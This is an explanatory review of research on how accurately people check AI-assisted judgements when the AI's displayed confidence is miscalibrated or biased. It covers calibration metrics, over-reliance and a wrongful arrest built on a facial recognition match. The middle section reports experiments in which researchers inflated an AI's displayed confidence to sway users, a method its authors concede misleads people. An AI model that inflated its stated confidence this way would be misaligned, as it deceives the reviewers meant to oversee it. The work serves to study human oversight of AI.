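# Human accuracy when checking AI-assisted judgements that are biased or miscalibrated

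## What miscalibration and bias are, and how checking is measured

In human review of AI-assisted judgements, an AI system (the assistant) supplies a forecast, rating, answer or recommendation, and a person (the reviewer) accepts, changes or rejects it. Organisations use this arrangement in the hope that the reviewer will catch the assistant's mistakes. An assistant is miscalibrated if the confidence it displays does not match how often it is right, and biased if its errors run mostly in one direction. Experiments on how such assistants change people's accuracy have become more common since about 2020, but they do not all measure the same thing.

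ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), written by the arrested man's own lawyers, describes an example of such a review. In December 2023 a sergeant in Jacksonville ran pictures of a suspect through a facial recognition system that searches more than 38.5 million images. The officer in charge recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived over 300 miles away. The officer telephoned Dillon, who said he had never visited the town and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not detected either of Dillon's cars in the county. A restaurant manager then picked Dillon's photograph out of six, and police arrested Dillon in August 2024. The prosecutor has since dropped the charges, according to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

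The 93% figure was easy to misread. A similarity score measures how close two mathematical descriptions of a face are, not the probability that both pictures show the same person, and the officer could not convert it into one. The photo line-up was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, while the other five photographs showed people who resembled Dillon, so the witness was always likely to choose him. Her choice repeated the software's error but looked like independent confirmation.

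The department's written policy already told officers to treat such results as leads and to make their own identification. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in another man's wrongful-arrest suit that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Rules like these make the reviewer responsible for checking the AI's conclusion. Measuring how well reviewers do this requires a few definitions.

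### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Calibration can only be judged over many claims. Even if the 93% in Florida had been a probability, one wrong match would not have been evidence of a fault, because a calibrated system would get about seven in every hundred matches wrong at that level.

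The commonest summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives the usual recipe: sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. In symbols,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N the total. An assistant that attaches 90% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

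The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over claims, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The same overconfident assistant, which displays 90% but is right 70% of the time, scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 on each wrong one, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Had it displayed 70%, its expected score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, an assistant with accuracy p and constant confidence c has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term is the expected score if confidence matched accuracy, and the second is the amount added by miscalibration. An assistant that attached 50% to every yes-or-no question would also score 0.25, so by this measure the overconfident assistant does no better than one with no information about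 the answers.

### Discrimination

A calibrated assistant can still be of little help to a reviewer. If an assistant is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer 70% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose which answers to check, a problem that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. The assistant lacks discrimination, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong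 one.

Suppose another assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 24 of its 30 errors are among the low-confidence answers, so a reviewer short of time can check those first. Its AUROC is 0.79 and its Brier score is 0.15.

If that assistant displayed 99% and 80% in place of 90% and 40%, its AUROC would stay at 0.79, because the answers would keep their order, but its Brier score would rise to about 0.22. The change would not hurt a reviewer who had learned from experience that this assistant's 80% answers are often wrong. A reviewer who took the number at face value would accept those answers, which include most of the errors.

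In real systems, a better-calibrated confidence measure can be worse at sorting right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution (how well the measure sorts answers), plus the built-in uncertainty of the questions. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied this split to small language models. The models' stated confidence, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for a measure based on agreement among repeated answers, but it had only half the resolution and a worse Brier score. Its calibration error was low largely because it stayed near the models' overall success rate of 28%.

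### Base-rate neglect

Some overconfidence comes from base-rate neglect, which is judging a case by its own features while ignoring how common the outcome is. Suppose an assistant screens 1,000 cases for something present in 2% of them, detects 90% of the true cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. It flags 18 of the 20 true cases and 98 of the 980 others, so about 15.5% of its 116 flags are correct.

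An assistant that neglects the base rate attaches a probability of 90% to each flag. By Bayes' rule, that would be correct if half of all cases were true. On the flagged cases its expected Brier score is about 0.69, where a forecast of 15.5% would score 0.13. Neglecting the base rate doesn't affect its discrimination, since flagged cases are still far more likely to be true than unflagged ones (about 0.2%). But its errors are mostly false alarms, with 98 of them and two misses. Its overall accuracy is 90%, while an assistant that never flagged anything would reach 98%.

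People make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a mammography test that detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of people without cancer. If 1% of the people tested have cancer, only about 7% of positive results are correct. Physicians asked for that figure often give the detection rate instead. A reviewer who is prone to the same mistake as the assistant will have difficulty correcting it.

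The same reasoning applies to searching a large database for a face, where the base rate is even lower. If the software wrongly matched only one image in a million (an invented rate), a search through 38.5 million images would still return about 38 wrong matches. If the real suspect is not in the database, every match is wrong, however high its score.

### Three yardsticks

Asking whether review works can mean three things. The first is whether the reviewer is more accurate with the assistant than without it, which matters when deciding whether to provide the tool. The second is whether the reviewer with the assistant is more accurate than the assistant alone. If not, the reviewer adds no accuracy and may reduce it, so keeping them needs another justification. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair is more accurate than either alone. The third is how often the reviewer is correct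 on items the assistant gets wrong, and people who present human review as a safeguard are making a claim about this rate.

Many studies report only part of this. Some compare the joint result only with the person alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calls for two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone, and a ceiling, which is the best accuracy achievable by combining the information in both predictions.

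A small piece of accounting connects the yardsticks. Let the assistant be right with probability p. Where it is right, its help raises the reviewer's accuracy by g points. Where it is wrong, its help lowers the reviewer's accuracy by l points. The net effect of the help is then

p·g − (1 − p)·l,

which is positive only if p exceeds l/(g + l).

In an invented example, a reviewer working alone is right on 60% of the items the assistant gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. With the assistant's help, the reviewer is right on 85% of the items the assistant gets right, so g is 25, and on 30% of those it gets wrong, so l is 30. The assistant's help raises the reviewer's overall accuracy if the assistant is right on more than 30/55 of items, or about 54.5%.

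| Assistant alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with assistant | Net effect of help | Reviewer on the assistant's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 74% | +14 points | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | +3 points | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 57.5% | −2.5 points | 30% |

With the 80% assistant, the reviewer does better than they would alone but worse than the assistant. With the 60% assistant, the reviewer does better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. With the 50% assistant, the reviewer would have done better without help. In every row, the reviewer catches half as many of the assistant's errors as they would have unaided. A reader who saw only the +14 would form a very different view of the reviewer's behaviour from one who saw only the 30%.

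The p in the rule has to describe the items that the reviewer sees. If the reviewer sees only the items that the screening assistant from the earlier example flags, p is 15.5%, not 90%, and with the same g and l the assistant's help would lower the reviewer's accuracy by about 21 points.

The values of g and l can also change. A display of high confidence that persuades people to follow the assistant more often raises both. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time alone and always follows the assistant has a g of 40 and an l of 60, so they break even when p is 60%, the same as their unaided accuracy. An expert who is right 90% of the time alone has at most 10 points to gain and 90 to lose. Confidence that discriminates well between correct and incorrect advice, however, can raise g while lowering l. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, even though a wrongful arrest and a missed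 lead differ in severity.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong (sometimes called misuse or automation bias). Under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right (sometimes called disuse or conservatism bias). Studies count these cases differently. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten counted any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten counted only the cases where the reviewer started with the right answer and gave it up.

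The gap between the counts can be large. Suppose the invented reviewer with the 80% assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is wrong on 20 of them. The reviewer would get 12 of those 20 right alone, but gets only six right after seeing the advice. On the broad count, the reviewer over-relies in 14 cases out of 20, or 70%. On the narrow count, assuming the reviewer's initial wrong answers all stay wrong, the figure is six out of 12, or 50%. The narrow count leaves out the eight questions on which the reviewer and the assistant made the same mistake independently. As von Felten and colleagues explain, researchers cannot tell from such agreement whether the person relied on the assistant or simply thought the same. That is a sound reason to leave those questions out of a study of psychology, but the eight errors still matter when judging a safeguard, because the reviewer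 did not correct them.

The narrow approach uses two rates. Relative self-reliance is how often reviewers whose first answer was correct keep it after incorrect advice. The invented reviewer does so in six of 12 cases. Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers whose first answer was incorrect switch to the correct one after correct advice. The invented reviewer starts wrong on 32 of the 80 questions the assistant gets right and ends wrong on 12, so the rate is 20 of 32, or 62.5%. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same patterns as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that the damaging response was more common than the sound one.

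### Answer first, or advice at once

To count switches, an experimenter must record the reviewer's answer before showing the advice. In the answer-first design, participants commit to an answer, then see the assistant's output and may revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. It lets experimenters see, for each item, whether the advice led the participant to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

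In the advice-at-once design, participants see the question and the assistant's output together. Four of the 22 experiments used it, some alongside the other design. If a participant agrees with the assistant, the experimenter cannot tell whether the advice changed the participant's answer. With a comparison group that works without advice, the experimenter can estimate average effects, including g and l, and so apply all three yardsticks, but still cannot observe individual switches.

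In much real work, people see the AI's advice before they have an answer of their own. The officer in Florida, for example, had no suspect until the software produced one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends having participants answer first because those who see the advice immediately have less reason to engage with the question, which can artificially inflate over-reliance. That objection is fair if the reviewers a study is meant to represent do engage, but if they are busy and inclined to skim, the higher figure may be more realistic.

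Asking people to answer before they see the advice can also change the behaviour under study. It is itself a way of working, and *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared it with showing the advice first among 19 veterinary radiologists. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance but also made people disregard correct advice more often, so both l and g in the accounting rule fell. First answers may also not stay independent of the assistant. Von Felten and colleagues found that, over a long session with a biased assistant, participants' answers drifted towards the diagnosis it was biased towards even before the advice appeared.

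Whatever the design, experimenters often choose p. An assistant that is rarely wrong gives them few errors to study, so they add more. The simulated assistant of Fregosi and colleagues was right on 10 of 20 puzzles. Von Felten and colleagues showed participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, although the models were right on 82% and 73% of test cases. Adding errors makes the third yardstick easier to measure, but it makes the average accuracy harder to apply to other settings. With the same behaviour, the invented reviewer above loses 2.5 points when the assistant is right half the time and gains 14 when it is right 80% of the time.

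## How people combine their own view with an overconfident assistant's

An assistant can raise or lower a reviewer's accuracy, depending partly on how much weight the reviewer gives its view. In simple cases, we can calculate the correct weight with Bayes' rule, and then work out when an overconfident assistant will do harm and when it might help.

### The correct weight

Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at the outset. The reviewer and the assistant hold separate evidence, which is independent in the sense that someone who already knew the true answer could not predict one party's evidence any better by seeing the other's. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Bayes' rule then tells the reviewer to multiply their own odds by the assistant's. Taking logarithms turns this into addition:

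L_final = L_own + L_assistant, where L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

L is called the log-odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below.

Suppose the reviewer gives "yes" a probability of 40%, and the assistant's evidence warrants 70%. The log-odds are −0.41 and 0.85, which add up to 0.44, or 61%, so the reviewer should switch from leaning "no" to leaning "yes". A reviewer who gives the assistant half weight adds only 0.42 and ends up undecided, near 50%.

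Now suppose the assistant is overconfident and displays 84.5%. The log-odds of that figure are 1.70, twice what the assistant's evidence warrants. The reviewer who gives the figure half weight again ends at 61%, which is correct. A reviewer who takes it at face value ends at 78%.

| Reviewer's own view | Correct answer | Half weight, 70% displayed | Half weight, 84.5% displayed | Full weight, 84.5% displayed |
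|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 61% | 50% | 61% | 78% |
| 20% | 37% | 28% | 37% | 58% |

The reviewer who starts at 20% should end near 37%, still on the side of "no". If they give the inflated figure full weight, they end at 58% and switch to "yes", even though the combined evidence supports "no". If a reviewer gives the displayed log-odds a weight of w, and the assistant multiplies its log-odds by k, the result is correct when w × k = 1. Exaggeration can therefore help people who under-weight advice, but it harms people who trust it fully. Because w differs from person to person and everyone sees the same display, no single value of k is correct for everyone.

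The combined estimate will also be wrong if the reviewer's own estimate is wrong. A reviewer whose evidence supports 40% but who overconfidently estimates 20% will end at 37% instead of 61%, even when giving full weight to a well-calibrated assistant. To an observer, this looks much like neglecting the assistant's advice.

Independence matters too. If a reviewer and an assistant each reach 80% from separate evidence, the combined answer is 94%. If they reached it by looking at the same photograph and noticing the same things, the answer is still 80%, because the second opinion contains nothing new. (When the two answers are not equally likely at the outset, both figures already include the base rate, so the reviewer has to subtract its log-odds once.)

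### How much weight people give

Psychologists usually measure how much people use advice by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

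Those figures suggest under-weighting, but they don't translate directly into the formula's w. In the example above, moving from 40% to the correct 61% is a weight of advice of 0.7. A reviewer who starts at 60% and hears an independent 70% should move past the advice to 78%, which is a weight of about 1.8. Researchers who cap the measure at 1 can't detect when a reviewer should have moved past the advice but didn't. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment that used such a cap, reports average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, so people gave the two sources similar weight.

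An average of about 0.4 can also come from very different behaviour. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated cases where people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare. With an overconfident assistant, a bolder display might therefore persuade someone who would otherwise have ignored the advice, or move someone who was already compromising too far towards the advice.

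### An experiment with exaggerated confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether exaggerating the confidence of AI advice can make up for people giving that advice too little weight. Online participants did one of four tasks: identifying a painting's period, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or judging a person's income level from census details. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could revise their response. They earned more for confidence in right answers and less for confidence in wrong ones, and they got no feedback during the task.

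The "AI" advice was really an average of answers from earlier participants who had worked without advice, so it was less confident on hard questions. It was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that it was right about 80% of the time.

| Task | Share of responses changed | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Advice alone |
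|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52.3% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 55.7% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 34.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 47.5% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

On every task, the advice made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it. The last column also shows that the advice on paintings and cities was considerably more accurate than the 80% participants had heard about, so some of their reluctance to copy it may have been a reasonable response to that lower figure.

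Participants often left their response unchanged, so Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled the behaviour in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their response, and another predicts by how much. Both use the person's initial confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the two agree, and background details such as age, education and opinion of AI. On people left out of the training data, the first network had an AUROC above 0.81. The second explained 73% of the variation in the size of the changes. According to the fitted model, people are most likely to change their response when the advice is confident and wrong. This is partly because most first answers were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them, and because even a small loss of confidence counts as a change.

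They then looked for the display that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If A is the log-odds of the answer that the advice favours, the display is

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

With α = 1 and β = 0 the advice is unchanged, and setting α to 2 doubles the log-odds, as in the worked example. β adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of all advice, however weak, so with β = 1 the display never falls below 73%. The best fit had a large β, which Vodrahalli and colleagues read as a sign that people ignore advice until it reaches a certain level of confidence. The function turned a 70% into roughly an 80%, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). A multiplier like α would suit people who consistently give advice half weight. The floor set by β suits people who first decide whether to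 use the advice at all, but it also hides cases where the assistant is close to guessing.

In simulation, the inflated display raised final accuracy by 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time, by 1.9 points at 79%, and by 3.1 points at 85%. To test this on people, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the inflated advice. Inflation improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, by about 2 to 6 points according to Stanford HAI's summary, and the gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. The researchers repeated the painting and city tasks in Britain without refitting the function, and found gains of 8.5 and 1.7 points. With the American and British data combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

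An extra experiment in the appendix makes it less clear why the inflated display worked. A further 100 people did the painting task with one of four displays: the original, the inflated one, or one that showed either moderate or high confidence for every piece of advice. After adjusting for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19 points with the original display, 28.5 with the inflated one, and 29.1 with the constant high one. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, too few to rank the last two reliably. Still, the constant high display gave no information about which advice was reliable, and it did about as well as the inflated one, which had been carefully fitted. The most likely explanation is that both persuaded people to follow advice that was nearly always better than their own judgement.

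The result depends on that condition, which held in all four tasks. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so people had far more chances to gain than to lose by following it more often. The published results average over good and bad advice, so they don't show how many more of the assistant's errors people accepted. Where the assistant is less reliable or the reviewer more expert, the same inflated confidence can lower accuracy, and other experiments have found harm from it.

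Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use. On whether altering the AI's confidence misleads users, they write, "We agree – in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user." They also note that they tested no experts and did not study how people adapt over time. A reviewer who discovers that the confidence figures are inflated has good reason to discount them, and the function that alters the figures would then need to be refitted for more suspicious users.

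### Radiologists and the twice-counted X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied the same problem among professionals, using an AI's unaltered probabilities. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, estimate the probability of various findings, and recommend whether to treat or follow up. The radiologists worked with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, in all four combinations. The AI, a model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was not given the clinical history.

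The experiment ran in three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. In the second and third versions, Agarwal and colleagues could compare a radiologist's view of the same patient with and without the AI.

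Most cases had no laboratory result to settle them, so accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. An ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have reached 0.88. Clinical history brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' average. Radiologists also paid attention to the AI's predictions, moving their probabilities 18% closer to them, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy on average in the two main findings.

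To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two views, using the log-odds sum with a separate weight on each term:

L_final = b × (AI's evidence) + d × L_own.

The AI's evidence is its log-odds after removing the base rate. A perfect reasoner whose own evidence was independent of the AI's would give full weight to both (b = d = 1). Radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight (b = 0.26) and their own reading close to full weight (d = 0.88). Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust does not explain the low weight they gave it. Randomly offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

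Under-weighting alone cannot explain the result, because someone who gives useful evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction and should improve a little. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. In Agarwal and colleagues' best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray.

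That can do damage, as an invented case shows. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, reads in the history that it is probably an old scar, and settles on 10%. The AI, which has the image but not the history, displays 30%. The radiologist should stay at 10%, because they have already taken the shadow into account. But 30% is above the base rate, so it looks like evidence for the finding, and with the estimated weights the radiologist goes up to 17%.

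Agarwal and colleagues sorted the real assessments by the direction in which treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist. In 22.5% of them it pointed in the wrong direction, and the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which averaged 0.22, grew by 0.042. In 25.1% it pointed in the right direction without overshooting, and the gap shrank by 0.095. In the rest it pointed in the right direction but risked overshooting, and the gap grew by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel out, so the average gap hardly changed.

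This limits what exaggeration could achieve. In the invented case, a display inflated enough to offset the low weight on the AI would move the radiologist from 10% to about 36%. It would correct the under-weighting but magnify the double counting, and the display cannot distinguish the two situations. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist, unless training can correct the mistakes. Their experiment did not test such training, and it used a 2019 model that gave only probabilities.

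### Who gives too little weight, and who too much

Few radiologists in that experiment resembled the average. About 48% improved with the AI, and radiologists varied widely in how they weighted its output against their own judgement. One likely reason for such differences is that some people judge their own ability better than others.

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 732 people judged whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Two thirds of the participants saw a calibrated AI's probability for half of the photographs. Seeing it raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from about 65%, but 68% of those who had this help still did worse than the AI alone. Without the AI, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and the average overconfidence across the whole group was 10.6 points. Among people of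 equal ability, those who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI. More confident people lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, because they overrode it, and less confident people on photographs where it was wrong. An AI that displayed inflated confidence would presumably help the more confident people and hurt the less confident ones.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among the 227 radiologists. Over 15 findings, counting a probability above 50% as a "yes", accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI gained more, by about 0.7 points for each standard deviation, and so did those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy, by about 0.5 points. Both effects are correlations, and the one for calibration loses statistical significance when Martin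 measures calibration with a binned error like the one defined earlier. Yu and colleagues, who had examined 140 of these radiologists, found that unaided performance did not reliably predict who would benefit.

People can give the AI too little influence because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the AI, and the remedies differ. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring, who co-authored the radiology experiment, attributes the radiologists' behaviour to neglect of the AI. Fact-checkers in another experiment mostly overrated their own information. Inflating the AI's confidence could in principle offset either error, but for the fact-checkers, only training their confidence in themselves would address the cause.

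A general dislike of machines explains less than one might expect. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, though an influential 2015 paper had found them less forgiving of an algorithm's errors than of a person's. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an attempt to reconcile such findings by reviewing 163 studies. People can also prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give both too little weight.

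The same person can also under-weight advice on one question and over-weight it on the next. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, used the same photographs with 377 participants, but the AI's advice was only "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". They collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs, before and after the advice. People hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with a confident view, and changed them by about 8 points when it contradicted a mild one. The largest changes came when the AI contradicted a confident view. People who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI disagreed.

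A fixed weight on log-odds cannot produce this. The AI gave the "over 21" verdict for 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. Treated as independent evidence, that verdict should move someone from 45% to about 69%, but participants in that range reached only about 53%. It should move someone from 2.5% to about 7%, but they reached 31.8%. By this formula, people under-weighted advice when they were unsure and greatly over-weighted it when it contradicted a firm belief. The large shifts may have been more reasonable than the formula suggests. Participants' first answers fell on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, so near-certainty was seldom justified, and being contradicted may have reminded them of that. Kovach and colleagues found that two rules without a log-odds sum fitted the average data better. In one of them, people move part of the way towards a belief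 that is consistent with the recommendation, and don't move if their belief is already consistent with it.

Telling people how good the AI is did little to change this. Half of the participants knew its overall accuracy and saw its success rates for each age group whenever it gave advice, but they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the others. People may also learn slowly from experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who watched an AI succeed and fail adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. A reviewer who learns at that rate will keep trusting an overconfident assistant's figures too much for some time after its record shows they are inflated.

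## Confidence that does not match accuracy, in numbers and in words

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how miscalibration affects reviewers by changing the confidence an AI displayed while holding its accuracy fixed. In each of two experiments, 126 people recruited online guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The "AI" was a script that was right on 70% of the photographs for everyone. Its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third, with individual figures up to 15 points above or below the average.

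### A ten-point exaggeration

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about how much they trusted the AI, and then judged 30 more photographs. They never learned which answers were right.

| Average confidence displayed | Switched to the AI's wrong answer (over-reliance) | Did not switch to its right answer (under-reliance) | Gain over first answers |
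|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI still helped people, though less than the calibrated one did. People were right on 65.1% of these photographs when working alone, roughly 72% with the overconfident AI, and roughly 77% with the calibrated one. The AI scored 70% by itself. Overconfidence did harm when the AI was wrong, as people switched to its wrong answer 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI.

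The under-reliance column overstates under-reliance because Li and colleagues counted every photograph on which the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer, even if the participant had already picked the right city. Counting switches is clearer. If the percentages are shares of the 21 photographs the AI got right and the nine it got wrong, which fits the other results, participants with the calibrated AI switched to a right answer about 5.7 times on average and to a wrong one about 2.5 times. The averages were about 5.6 and 3.7 with the overconfident AI, and 3.5 and 2.7 with the underconfident AI.

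The extra ten points of confidence therefore led people to accept more bad advice but no more good advice, so in the earlier accounting rule, l rose while g stayed the same. There was probably little good advice left to accept. If people started out wrong on about a third of the 21 photographs, as their unaided accuracy suggests, they had about seven mistakes to correct, and those with the calibrated AI already corrected more than three quarters of them. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence helped, but they used more accurate advice, so the exaggeration made fewer wrong answers persuasive.

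Li and colleagues asked participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI chose correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Most thought the confidence was about right, and the three groups trusted the AI about equally.

That is hardly surprising, since they had no feedback. Even feedback on ten photographs would not have been enough to show whether the assistant was overconfident. A well-calibrated assistant that displays 80% confidence will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, so a person who counts seven right answers can't tell whether the shortfall is due to overconfidence or chance.

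### Telling people about the miscalibration

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues told each participant in writing, before the practice round, that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. As before, they received no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

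With the statements, about 74% of people who had the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 76% of those who had the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell from 41% to 32%, close to the 29% among people who had a calibrated AI and the same feedback. Disclosure would have worked fairly well if the only aim had been to stop people adopting the AI's errors.

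Disclosure hardly changed overall accuracy. Participants improved on their first answers by 8.0 points with disclosure and 7.2 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with the calibrated AI gained 12.5 points. With the overconfident AI, under-reliance rose from 73% to 80% after disclosure. Participants made about one fewer switch to a wrong answer, but also about 1.5 fewer switches to a right one.

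After the warning, people trusted the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as good as before. Their average rating of the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. The sensible response would have been to subtract ten points from each displayed figure and otherwise treat the advice as before.

Seeing the AI make mistakes during practice does not explain the fall. The group with the calibrated AI had the same feedback on an equally accurate AI, and its trust fell only from 5.2 to 5.0. In the underconfident group, trust in the AI's answers fell from 5.0 to 4.4, even though participants had learned that the AI was right more often than its figures suggested. They also gained only 7.0 points. People seem to have treated any mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a sign of a generally poor system. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social expectations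 to computers, so that overconfidence comes across as arrogance and low confidence as a lack of skill.

The warning may have made things worse. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one, and it did not explain how to correct the figures. A more specific warning, such as "when this system shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time", might work better, but Li and colleagues did not test one. They argue that the fundamental solution is to calibrate the confidence before anyone sees it. Reviewers would then not need to correct the figures themselves, which few of them seem to do.

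### When the label points the wrong way

Li and colleagues defined calibration by the average, so their calibrated AI could still display high confidence in a wrong answer. Fregosi and colleagues studied individual questions of that kind. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice from a scripted AI, with an Italian label meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

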